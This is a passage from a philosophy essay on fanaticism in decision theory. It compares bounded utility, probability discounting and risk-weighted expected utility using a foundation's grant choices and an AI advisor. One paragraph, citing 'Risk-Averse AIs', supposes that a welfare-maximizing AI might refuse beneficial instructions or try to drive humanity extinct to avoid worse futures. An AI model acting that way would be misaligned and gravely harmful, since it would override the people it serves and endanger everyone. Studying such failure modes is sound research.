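where x is the number of lives saved and B sets how fast utility levels off. Saving B lives gives 63 percent of the maximum utility, and saving ten times B gives 99.995 percent. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because an agent with this function is equally averse to a gamble of a given size however much it already has. (The usual measure of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals 1/B everywhere.) *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI models to approximate this function for money and other resources, points out that CARA agents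 satisfy all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

In the small-chance version of the foundation case, the safe bet has a utility of 1 − e^(−2,000/B), and the long shot has an expected utility of 10⁻⁹ × (1 − e^(−10¹³/B)).

| B | Safe bet | Long shot | Better option | Most sure lives worth giving up for a 1 in 10⁹ chance of any payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.002 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Safe bet | 0.001 |
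| 10¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Safe bet | 10 |
| 2 × 10¹² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ | Almost level | 2,000 |
| 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Long shot | 10,000 |

With B = 10⁶, the safe bet has two million times the expected utility of the long shot, but with B = 10¹³, the long shot's is about three times higher. The two are equal near B = 2 × 10¹², where saving 2,000 people has a utility of about 2,000/B = 10⁻⁹, the maximum expected utility of a one-in-a-billion chance.

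The utility functions in all four rows obey the same axioms and are bounded, so an advisor that says only that its utility function is bounded has told the foundation nothing about this grant. *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that a high enough cap can still lead to verdicts that look fanatical.

### What could justify a value of B

One possible justification is that value has a ceiling, so each further life saved really matters less. Beckstead and Thomas call this perhaps the most natural way to explain why someone would stop taking the devil's trades. It is somewhat plausible for extra years in one person's life, but much less so for the number of people saved. With B = 10⁶, once ten million people are safe, saving one more counts for about 1/22,000 as much as saving the first did, though that person has just as much to lose.

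B could instead describe an attitude to risk, with every life still equally valuable. The foundation might then find its B by asking how many people it would need to save for certain to give up a 50 percent chance of saving any number, however large. For a CARA agent, the answer is about 0.69 × B. Few people have a settled view on this choice, but if the foundation's answer is about 700,000, its B is 10⁶. For B to be 2 × 10¹², the value at which the verdict on the long shot changes, the answer would have to be about 1.4 trillion, or 170 times the world's population.

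Choices among ordinary grants also reveal little about B. With B = 10⁶, a 50 percent chance of saving 4,000 people is as good as saving 1,998 for certain. With B = 10¹³, it is as good as saving 2,000 for certain, to within a millionth of a life. A foundation could make grants of this size for decades without revealing which of the two functions it had, even though they lead to opposite choices about the long shot.

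A third way to choose B is to start from tiny probabilities. When p is small, a chance p of any payoff, however large, is worth at most about B × p sure lives. Someone unwilling to sacrifice more than ten people for a one-in-a-billion chance of anything should therefore choose a B of about 10¹⁰. Values near this may be the most defensible. The advisor would still give up 2,000 sure lives for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff, and it would choose a 50% chance of saving ten trillion lives over saving five billion people for certain. But 10¹⁰ is a compromise between intuitions about particular gambles, and a fanatic will ask why the rule should reflect those intuitions.

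*Risk-Averse AIs* has an easier task, because it chooses a number for its effects on the AI's behaviour. Its main example corresponds to a B of $100. An AI with that function would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of owning the universe. The paper acknowledges that this looks unwise, but argues that an AI's attitude to its own pay need not seem sensible to anyone else. That defence doesn't work for an advisor, because it applies its rule to other people's lives.

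### When the world is almost safe

In the small-shift version, where the ten trillion start with a 50 percent chance of being saved, an advisor with B = 10⁶ prefers the safe bet by a factor of about a million.

Now suppose that q, the chance that the ten trillion will be lost, is much lower than 50 percent. If the ten trillion survive, utility is already so close to its ceiling that saving 2,000 more people adds practically nothing. If the ten trillion are lost, saving the 2,000 adds 0.002. The safe bet therefore raises expected utility by 0.002 × q, while the shift raises it by 10⁻⁹ whatever q is. The advisor prefers the shift once q falls below about 5 in 10 million.

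According to Tarsney's argument from circular preferences, anyone whose utility function is bounded but always rises with value must sometimes prefer a tiny shift in this way, so bounded utility isn't anti-fanatical in general. This advisor judges a project by the proportion of the remaining risk it removes. With B = 10⁶, it would forgo saving 2,000 lives for certain in order to remove more than 0.2 percent of the risk, even if the whole risk is one in a trillion.

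The advisor can value tiny shifts in probability even more than an expected value maximizer does. Suppose q is 10⁻⁸ and a grant would lower it by 10⁻¹⁰. The grant saves 1,000 people in expectation, so an expected value maximizer would rather save 2,000 people for certain. The bounded advisor makes the grant, because 10⁻¹⁰ is five times 0.002 × 10⁻⁸.

A larger B makes the problem more common. With B = 10¹⁰, the advisor switches to the foundation's long shot once q is below 0.5 percent, and many people think the risk of human extinction in the near future is lower than that. The advisor would then tell a client who is optimistic about humanity's chances to prioritize a fixed, tiny reduction in the risk over saving 2,000 people, but would tell a pessimistic client to save the 2,000 people.

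### Losses and the missing floor

The CARA function is bounded above but not below. As x becomes more negative, e^(−x/B) grows without limit. An advisor using this function is therefore still fanatical about losses, because it would accept any sure loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a large enough one.

In the small-danger version with B = 10⁶, sacrificing 2,000 people has a utility of −0.002. Leaving the danger in place has an expected utility of 10⁻⁹ × (1 − e^(10,000,000)), a negative number with more than four million digits. The advisor therefore makes the sacrifice, as an expected value maximizer would. But the maximizer would sacrifice at most 10,000 people to remove the danger, while this advisor would accept the certain deaths of all but about 21 million of the ten trillion people to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance that all of them die.

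Raising B makes this less extreme, but an advisor that also refuses the long shot cannot raise it far enough to solve the problem. At B = 2 × 10¹², where the advisor only just prefers the safe bet, it would sacrifice about 295,000 people to remove the danger. Every smaller B gives a higher number, such as 9.8 trillion at B = 10¹⁰. Extra caution about disasters has some appeal. Many people who dislike gambling for enormous gains would sacrifice a good deal to avoid enormous losses, but it is hard to believe they would sacrifice this much.

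*Risk-Averse AIs* discusses the same danger in an AI that cares only about human welfare and has this attitude to risk. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would very slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. The paper advises companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximization.

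The obvious fix is to add a floor. An S-shaped function has one because it levels off for losses as well as gains. For example, it can keep the formula above for gains and use e^(x/B) − 1 for losses, so that no loss has a utility below −1. In the small-danger version with B = 10⁶, leaving the danger in place now lowers expected utility by at most 10⁻⁹, while sacrificing 2,000 people lowers it by 0.002, so the advisor accepts the danger rather than sacrificing them.

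But near the floor, further losses barely lower utility, so the advisor will recommend desperate gambles. Suppose ten million people will die unless the foundation takes a gamble that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise kills ten trillion people. The sure loss has a utility of −0.99995 and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.9999, so the advisor recommends the gamble, even though it is extremely unlikely to succeed and has a far worse expected value.

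Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk seeking even less plausible than the caution that a ceiling produces. They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, since later years of a bad life don't seem less bad than earlier ones.

### Caution near the ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas describe a machine that saves 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the modified machine will fail 1 percent of the time and then save only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. The engineer then offers more changes, each of which multiplies the main payoff by ten and lowers the number saved after a failure by one. After a thousand changes, the machine saves an astronomical number of people when it works and nobody when it fails.

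Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to reject at least one change in some series like this. With B = 10⁶, the advisor accepts the first five changes and rejects the sixth, which would raise the main payoff from 100 million people saved to a billion. It rejects the sixth to avoid one more death in an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, even though the probability that the extra 900 million people would be saved is 99 times higher.

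A ceiling can also lead the advisor to choose an option that is worse for everyone affected. Suppose the safe option saves people picked at random from the same ten trillion whom the long shot might save. The long shot gives each of them a 1 in 10⁹ chance of survival. With B = 10⁶, the advisor would rather save one person picked at random, which gives each of them a 1 in 10¹³ chance, 10,000 times smaller. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes this as a general drawback of combining total utilitarianism with bounded utility, because the combination sometimes recommends prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

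A defender can reply, as Tarsney does about the two spaceships, that it is reasonable to care whether anyone survives at all. That supports saving one person for certain over a very small chance of saving many, but it is less convincing when an advisor's recommendations add up. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites a 1963 result by Paul Samuelson, which implies that a CARA agent who rejects a gamble also rejects any number of independent copies of it. The paper counts this in CARA's favour, because a sophisticated AI can't talk itself out of caution by considering how often it will face the same choice.

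The same property looks like a fault in the foundation's advisor. Suppose ten billion foundations face independent versions of the choice. They would save 20 trillion people if they all took the safe bet. If they all took the long shot, there would be a 99.7 percent chance that at least three would succeed, saving 30 trillion or more. With B = 10⁶, the advisor still recommends the safe bet to all of them, because there is a 1 in 22,000 chance that every long shot fails.

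### How good the rest of the world is

If utility depends on the total value in the world, a ceiling can make the foundation's choice depend on unrelated facts. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people can't have trivial value just because things went very well in remote galaxies long ago.

CARA avoids part of this problem. Let X be the number of lives a grant saves and W the number of good lives elsewhere. If the two are independent, the average of e^(−(X + W)/B) equals the average of e^(−X/B) times the average of e^(−W/B). The second factor is the same for every grant, so it doesn't affect how they rank. An advisor with this function doesn't need to know how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, or how much good other donors are doing, as long as those facts are unconnected to what its own grant achieves. According to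 *Risk-Averse AIs*, only CARA and risk neutrality have this property. Neither has both a ceiling and a floor, so an advisor that adopts an S-shaped function, which has both, to escape fanaticism about losses must give up this property.

The property also fails when the background is connected to the payoff. In the small-shift version, the extra 10⁻⁹ pays off only if the ten trillion would otherwise have been lost, which is why that version depends on q. For the same reason, the advisor must switch to the long shot if a distant galaxy is empty exactly when the long shot succeeds.

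Beckstead and Thomas give a stranger example. The people of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible and someone falsified the records. Suppose the theory has a probability of 1 in 10⁹, and the happy past would contain 100 million more good lives than the terrible one. One grant saves a million people if the records are true, and another saves one person if they are false. With B = 10⁶, the CARA advisor chooses the second grant, because if the records are true, the world's utility is already so near the ceiling that a million more lives add almost none.

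Background outcomes can cause problems even when they are independent of the choice. *Tiny probabilities of great value* reports that stochastic dominance leads to fanaticism when combined with the principle that independent, distant prospects never matter. CARA appears to satisfy both principles while rejecting the long shot. It avoids fanaticism only because any background that would make the long shot stochastically dominant puts so much probability on terrible outcomes that the average of e^(−W/B) is infinite. Both grants then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so CARA no longer ranks them.

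## Ignoring very small chances (probability discounting)

Unlike a ceiling on utility, probability discounting lets the advisor count each life in full, however many other people survive. But the advisor treats any chance below some threshold as zero. The foundation's long shot is then worthless, and would be even if it could save ten trillion times as many people.

### Where to put the threshold

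Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small chances in a 1714 letter, a year after raising the problem behind the St. Petersburg game. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen, 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

Later writers proposed specific thresholds below which a chance can be ignored. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion comes from the chance that a fair coin lands tails at least fifty times in a row. The St. Petersburg game is worth about $13 with Buffon's threshold and about $50 with Monton's.

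These figures mostly reflect the chances people do ignore, which is weak evidence about which ones they should ignore. Monton accepts that the threshold is subjective within reason. Kosonen replies that this may be fine for private preferences but is less plausible for judging which of two prospects is morally better.

Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore small enough chances. Monton made the stronger claim in 2019 that a rational agent must ignore them. Smith also lets the threshold for ignoring a chance vary with the situation, so in a problem with finitely many outcomes, it could be lower than every outcome's probability. His view therefore need not rule out the foundation's long shot.

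Any chance that meets the threshold keeps its full weight, wherever the threshold is set. With a threshold of 0.01 percent (Buffon's 1 in 10,000), an advisor would let five billion people die for a 0.01 percent chance of saving 100 trillion. Kosonen doubts that any threshold could rule out every objectionable gamble without also ruling out acceptable ones.

### Splitting an outcome until it disappears

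The simplest version is outcome discounting. The advisor deletes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the other probabilities to add up to 1, and then maximizes expected value.

Suppose an advisor ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.01 percent, and a vaccine grant has a 1 percent chance of saving about 500,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The grant saves about 5,000 people in expectation, so it beats saving 2,000 for certain. But suppose the advisor treats each exact number of people saved as a separate outcome. If success is equally likely to save any whole number of people from 499,501 to 500,500, each of those thousand outcomes has a probability of 0.001 percent. The advisor ignores them all and concludes that the grant is certain to save nobody, even though the same grant has only been described more precisely.

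Pruss (2022) gives a purer example, a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but every outcome is so improbable that someone who ignores very small chances would have no outcomes left to evaluate.

The discounter could lower the threshold until at least one outcome meets it. That helps in Pruss's game but not with the vaccine grant, because saving nobody has a 99 percent chance and already meets any threshold. Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as one outcome, which seems the least arbitrary way to count them, but saving 499,998 people isn't exactly as good as saving 499,999, so those outcomes would stay separate. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighbouring outcomes before discounting. This works if the groups are large enough, but the grant's value then depends on the group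 size. If the advisor merges the vaccine numbers in tens, each group just reaches the threshold and the grant is worth 5,000 lives, but if it merges them in fives, the grant is worth nothing.

### Dominance, and states instead of outcomes

Yoaav Isaacs and others have objected that discounting conflicts with dominance. Suppose someone offers the foundation its long shot for free. Accepting might save ten trillion people and can't do any harm, but a discounter treats both accepting and declining as certain to save nobody.

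Monton responds by adding dominance as a further rule. A discounter could also use the neglected chances to break ties. Kosonen shows that a tiebreaker isn't enough, using two lotteries that depend on a random number from 1 to 100.

| | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Second lottery | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second lottery is better if the number is 50 and otherwise just as good. Suppose the threshold is 3 percent. The chance of $100 is 1 percent in the first lottery and 2 percent in the second, so the discounter deletes that prize from both. The first lottery then offers a 50 in 99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and the second offers a 49 in 98 chance of $10, worth $5.00. The discounter therefore picks the first lottery even though it is worse, and a tie-breaking rule would not help because the two values are not tied.

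State discounting avoids this mistake because the advisor ignores improbable states rather than improbable outcomes. A state is a way the world might turn out that determines what each option would lead to. The advisor therefore ignores the numbers 50 and 51 for both lotteries, finds the lotteries equal, and uses the tiebreaker to choose the second. State discounting also favours the safe bet in the small-shift version of the foundation case, as Barrett's rule does, because the long shot makes a difference only in a state with probability 1 in 10⁹.

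But state discounting can produce circular preferences. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 2 percent, and numbers belong to the same state if they lead to the same results:

- A pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 whatever the number.
- C pays $1,000 on the number 1, and otherwise $1.

When the discounter compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2 percent chance, which is just enough to count, so A is worth $20 and the discounter prefers it. When comparing B with C, the discounter ignores the number 1 because it has only a 1 percent chance, and so prefers B, worth $10, to C, worth $1. When comparing C with A, the discounter treats 1 and 2 as separate states because C pays differently in each. The discounter ignores both and prefers C, worth $1, to A, worth nothing.

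The discounter could define the states by looking at all three options together, which makes B the winner. But A beats B when C is absent, so a client could change the advisor's recommendation from A to B by mentioning C, which neither of them wants.

### Trimming the tails

Pruss considers a more charitable reading of discounting, in which the advisor deletes improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. This reading doesn't specify which outcomes to delete first. Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, starts with the most extreme outcomes. The advisor orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, removes 0.01 percent of the probability from each end, scales up the remaining probabilities to total 1, and maximizes expected value.

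Under tail discounting, splitting an outcome does little harm. The vaccine grant's thousand possible successes stay together at the top of the order, so the advisor ignores only the ten highest and still values the grant at about 4,950 lives. If ordinary expected value breaks ties, tail discounting also avoids choosing the worse of Kosonen's two lotteries.

In the small-chance version of the foundation case, all ten trillion survivors are in the best 0.01 percent of the long shot's outcomes. The advisor ignores those outcomes and recommends the safe bet. In the small-danger version, it ignores the possible disaster and refuses to sacrifice 2,000 people to prevent it.

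In the small-shift version, by contrast, cutting 0.01 percent from each end removes a few of the cases in which the ten trillion survive and as many of those in which they don't. The extra 10⁻⁹ lies in the middle of the distribution, so the advisor counts it in full. Scaling up the remaining probabilities raises its value slightly, from 10,000 lives to 10,002. The advisor therefore recommends the long shot, as an expected value maximizer would. Tarsney concludes that tail discounting is no less fanatical than expected value about small changes in middling probabilities.

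The recommendation also depends on how likely the ten trillion were to survive anyway. If that chance is 0.009 percent, the advisor ignores it entirely and recommends the safe bet. If it is 0.011 percent, the advisor recommends the long shot. The advisor also ignores the danger once the ten trillion are more than 99.99 percent safe, whereas an advisor with bounded utility favors removing the remaining risk more strongly as the world gets safer.

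Under tail discounting, an outcome in the middle of the ranking counts however improbable it is. Kosonen points out that the view therefore wouldn't ignore near-term human extinction even if its probability were negligible, as long as there were non-negligible chances of both a worse outcome and a better one.

### Comparing prospects quantile by quantile

Quantile discounting applies the threshold to the comparison between two prospects instead of to each one separately. A quantile is a position in a prospect's range of results, ordered from worst to best. The median, for example, is the 50 percent quantile. The advisor compares the two prospects at every quantile. If X has the better result over less than 0.01 percent of the range and Y has the better result over a clearly larger part, the advisor chooses Y, no matter how much better X's results are in that small part.

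In the small-shift version, the safe bet saves 2,000 more people than the long shot across almost the whole range. The long shot does better only in a band just below the median, a billionth of the range wide, where it saves ten trillion people and the safe bet saves 2,000. The advisor ignores this band and recommends the safe bet.

| Version | Expected value | Tail discounting (0.01%) | Quantile discounting (0.01%) |
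|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance | Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet |
| Small shift | Long shot | Long shot | Safe bet |
| Small danger | Pay | Do not pay | Do not pay |

Quantile discounting matches the intuition against long shots in all three versions, but it leads to circular preferences. Tarsney proves that this happens whenever someone always prefers a sure improvement to a small enough shift. An advisor that uses quantile discounting takes every step of such a circle, because each step makes things worse over less than 0.01 percent of the range.

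Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise form of probability discounting either gives fanatical verdicts of its own, as tail discounting does, or produces circular preferences, as quantile discounting does. ("Nicolausian discounting" is Monton's name for the view, after Nicolaus Bernoulli.)

Such circles are too long to exploit at Monton's threshold. But with a threshold of 0.01 percent, a circle takes only about ten thousand choices, and a widely used model could make that many recommendations in a day.

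### Paying to keep a terrible gamble

Tail discounting also violates independence, the axiom that mixing the same extra prospect into both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking unchanged. Kosonen uses this violation to build a money pump.

Doing nothing is better than taking a gamble with an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. Suppose a package pays a client $1 unless an event with a 2 percent probability occurs, in which case the client faces the gamble. The overall chance of losing $1 million is then 1 percent. An advisor with a 1 percent threshold cuts off the loss and values the package at $1. If the package instead paid nothing when the event occurred, the advisor would value it at about 99 cents. The advisor therefore prefers the package that contains the gamble, and would do so however large the possible loss.

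Suppose the client holds that package and may drop the gamble if the event occurs. The advisor can foresee that it would then recommend dropping the gamble, because the chance of losing $1 million would be 50 percent. Keeping the option is therefore equivalent to holding the 99-cent package, so the advisor tells the client to pay a fraction of a cent now to give up the option. The client has then paid to keep a gamble they already had, and can no longer drop it.

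The advisor could avoid the fee by planning to keep the gamble and sticking to the plan. But if the event occurred, it would have to recommend a 50 percent chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory would recommend this, which seems right. Fanatics also face a money pump, in the game with the green and blue coins, but it requires infinitely many possible outcomes. The pump against discounters requires only a few sums of money and a single unlikely event, so it is a more practical worry for an advisor.

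### A small risk repeated a billion times

Buffon's 56-year-old can reasonably ignore the chance of dying today. But if the daily risk stays at 1 in 10,000 and he ignores it every day for a year, he will have ignored a 3.6 percent chance of dying. Isaacs raised a problem about series of choices, and Smith and Monton replied that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together. Their reply doesn't help with Kosonen's money pump, which has no long series of similar choices, but it matters a lot for an advisor with many users.

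If each of n independent choices has a probability p of causing some harm, the chance that at least one harm occurs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million choices, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, that is about 63 percent. An advisor that considers each choice separately and ignores probabilities below 0.01 percent would ignore the harm every time.

Suppose a model gives a billion pieces of advice a year, and each time its most convenient suggestion has an independent chance of killing one person that is just small enough for the model to ignore.

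| Threshold for each answer | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 100,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 6,900 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million |

Kosonen describes a similar problem for separate agents. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Firing has a small downside, so if every operator ignores tiny chances, none of them fires and the asteroid strikes, though together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Kosonen proposes that each agent consider whether everyone's choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. It is hard to say whose choices should be counted together and how anyone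 could know what choices other people face.

An AI model is in a better position than the asteroid operators. Its developer can estimate how often a type of question comes up, and copies of the same model tend to answer it in the same way, so one answer is good evidence about many others. Applying the threshold to each answer separately is hard to defend when the harms are independent. If a policy covers a billion answers and its total risk must stay below 0.01 percent, the threshold for each answer has to be about 10⁻¹³.

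But applying the threshold to the whole policy can also lead the model to recommend the long shots again. Suppose a model advises n foundations, each with an independent version of the small-chance case, and applies tail discounting at 0.01 percent to the total number of lives saved. The safe bets are worth 2,000n lives. After trimming, the long shots are worth about (10⁻⁹n − 10⁻⁴) × 10¹³ lives, as long as that is above zero. The two are equal at about n = 125,000. The advice to each foundation therefore depends on how many others the model advises, since it recommends the safe bet to all of them below that number and the long shot to all of them above it. Just above it, the model gives up 250 million certain lives for a 1 in 8,000 chance of saving anybody.

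If all the long shots would succeed or fail together, the model keeps recommending the safe bet no matter how many foundations ask. But harms can be linked too. A single flaw in a model could affect every conversation it has, and a policy with a 0.01 percent threshold would ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of a flaw that kills a billion people. A far lower threshold, such as 1 in 10¹², would count that risk, but it would also count the foundation's long shot. The policy could use a lower threshold for harms than for gains, but the same ten trillion lives can count as a gain or a loss depending on whether one assumes they would otherwise have been lost.

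## Giving worse outcomes more weight (risk-weighted expected utility)

Tail discounting ignores some chances completely and counts the rest almost in full. In the 1980s, economists developed a more gradual, rank-dependent approach, in which an outcome's weight depends partly on how it ranks among the prospect's other outcomes. A cautious agent can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less, without ignoring either. John Quiggin published an early version in 1982, calling it "anticipated utility". The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) builds on this approach to develop a theory of rational choice called risk-weighted expected utility.

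### How the weights work

One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to reach. Then add the step up to the second-worst outcome, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well, and continue in the same way up to the best outcome. Buchak's rule follows the same procedure but first applies a risk function r to each chance. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the outcomes from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the chance of doing at least as well as xᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is then

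u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r must equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. An r that curves upward, such as r(p) = p², makes the agent risk-averse. In the extreme case, r is zero for every probability below 1, and the agent considers only the worst outcome.

With r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally. This person values a gamble as if they had to play it twice and keep the worse result, because the chance that two independent plays both reach some level is the square of the chance that one does.

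### Why an attitude to risk differs from a valuation

Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would value the second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to give both of them a utility function that levels off, which is right for Alice and wrong for Bob. A trustee of the foundation could be like Bob, valuing every life equally but still wanting a guarantee.

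For Buchak, the risk function describes how far Bob is willing to risk something worse for a chance of something better. This is separate from his beliefs, such as how likely he thinks he is to lose, and from his desires, such as how much he would mind losing. Buchak thinks Bob can rationally decide this for himself, just as he can choose his own goals. Arif Ahmed explains in a review of her book *Risk and Rationality* that she considers maximizing expected utility one rational way to choose, but not the only one.

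Two well-known results support the separation. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that explaining modest caution by the utility function alone has absurd consequences. Suppose someone whose utility function levels off would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. Expected utility theory implies that they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, however large the prize.

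The other result is Maurice Allais's paradox of 1953. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89 percent chance of nothing, shared by both options, becomes an 89 percent chance of $1 million. Under the independence axiom, a shared change can't affect the ranking, so no utility function fits both preferences.

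Risk-weighted expected utility can fit both choices. If $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2, and r(p) = p², then the 10 percent chance in the first choice is worth 0.02 and the 11 percent chance 0.012. In the second choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.99. Lowering a probability from 100 to 99 percent reduces its weight almost ten times as much as lowering it from 11 to 10 percent.

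### The foundation's three choices

The table applies r(p) = p² to the foundation case, with utility equal to the number of lives.

| Version | Certain option | Option that rests on a tiny probability | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance | 2,000 | 0.00001 | Safe bet |
| Small shift | 2.5 × 10¹² + 2,000 | 2.5 × 10¹² + 10,000 | Long shot |
| Small danger | −2,000 | about −20,000 | Paying |

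In the small-chance version, the advisor squares 10⁻⁹ to get 10⁻¹⁸, so the long shot is worth one hundred-thousandth of a life. In the small-danger version, the chance of avoiding the disaster is 1 − 10⁻⁹, which squares to about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the danger counts as a loss of about 20,000 lives, twice the expected loss of 10,000. In terms of the two draws, the long shot pays off only if both succeed, but the disaster happens if either goes badly.

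This weighting shrinks tiny chances of a gain far more than it enlarges tiny chances of a loss. If r(p) = p^k, the advisor multiplies the probability of an unlikely loss by about k but raises the probability of an unlikely gain to the power k. With k = 1.5, a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss counts for about 1.5 times its expected value, while a one-in-a-billion chance of a gain counts for only about 1/32,000 of its expected value.

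In the small-shift version, the advisor agrees with an expected value maximizer. The slope of p² at 50 percent is 1, so an extra 10⁻⁹ of probability there keeps its full weight and is still worth 10,000 lives.

### Why the rule is still fanatical

The safe bet wins the small-chance version only because the prize is too small. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²² people is worth 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²² = 10,000 lives, more than the safe bet's 2,000. In general, a chance p of saving N people, and otherwise nobody, is worth r(p) × N. If r(p) is at all above zero, a large enough N beats any sure gain. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Calvin Baker (2024) likewise concludes that Buchak's theory has serious difficulty with fanaticism even when all payoffs are finite.

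The switch to the long shot comes at 2 × 10²¹ lives, the same point as in the model that applied Cramér's square root to lives. When each bet yields either its prize or nothing, squaring the chance gives the same ranking as taking the square root of the prize. The two models disagree in the small-shift version, where the square root favours the safe bet because saving 2,000 people adds far more utility if the ten trillion are lost than if they are saved.

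A St. Petersburg game can also have infinite value under risk weighting. With r(p) = p², the version with prizes of 2, 4, 8, … lives is worth just 3 lives, but a version with prizes of 4, 16, 64, … lives is worth infinitely many. The money pump with the green and blue coins works again once the prizes grow that fast.

Unless utility has a ceiling, the only way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating is to make r zero for small enough chances. Tail discounting does this. Cutting 0.01 percent from each end of a prospect is the same as using an r that is 0 up to 0.01 percent, 1 from 99.99 percent, and rises in a straight line in between. But an advisor with such an r needs an extra rule for tiny chances of a gain with no downside, as do other advisors that discount small probabilities.

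A risk-averse agent can't escape fanaticism about losses in this way. It would ignore a one-in-a-billion danger only if r reached 1 at a probability below 1. No function that starts at 0 and curves upward throughout can do this, and every such function gives a danger at least as much weight as its probability.

### Catastrophic risks

Rethink Priorities notes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* that people may appeal to caution when they fund work against unlikely catastrophes. Buchak's rule supports them if extinction is the worst possible outcome. Suppose the ten trillion have a probability b of surviving. With r(p) = p², raising b by 10⁻⁹ is worth about 2b × 10,000 lives. That is nearly 20,000 lives if b is close to 1, but less than the 2,000 sure lives if b is below 0.1. An advisor using this rule should therefore favor preventing extinction more strongly when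 it thinks survival is more likely.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) points out that some futures would be worse than extinction. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities concern humanity's long-run future, and many want to reduce the risk of extinction. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, valued in years of extremely happy life. The last column is calculated here from his figures using r(p) = p^1.5, a moderate level of caution at which a 50 percent chance of 100 is worth about 35.

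| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Risk-weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |

The happy future outweighs the miserable one by a hundred to one in expected value, but after risk weighting the miserable future outweighs the happy one by almost five to one. Suppose a charity lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes the other futures proportionally more likely. Expected value rises by about a billion happy years, but risk-weighted value falls. Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the longtermists' way of valuing outcomes should prefer a charity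 that works for a painless end to humanity. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject that way of valuing outcomes, and Pettigrew doesn't say whether they should.

The result holds whatever the initial risk of extinction. With an exponent of 1.6, it also holds if art, science and other achievements make the happy future eight times as valuable. It is less robust if both charities also spend some of their money on improving any future in which humanity survives. With an exponent of 1.5, even a modest improvement of this kind makes preventing extinction the better choice again.

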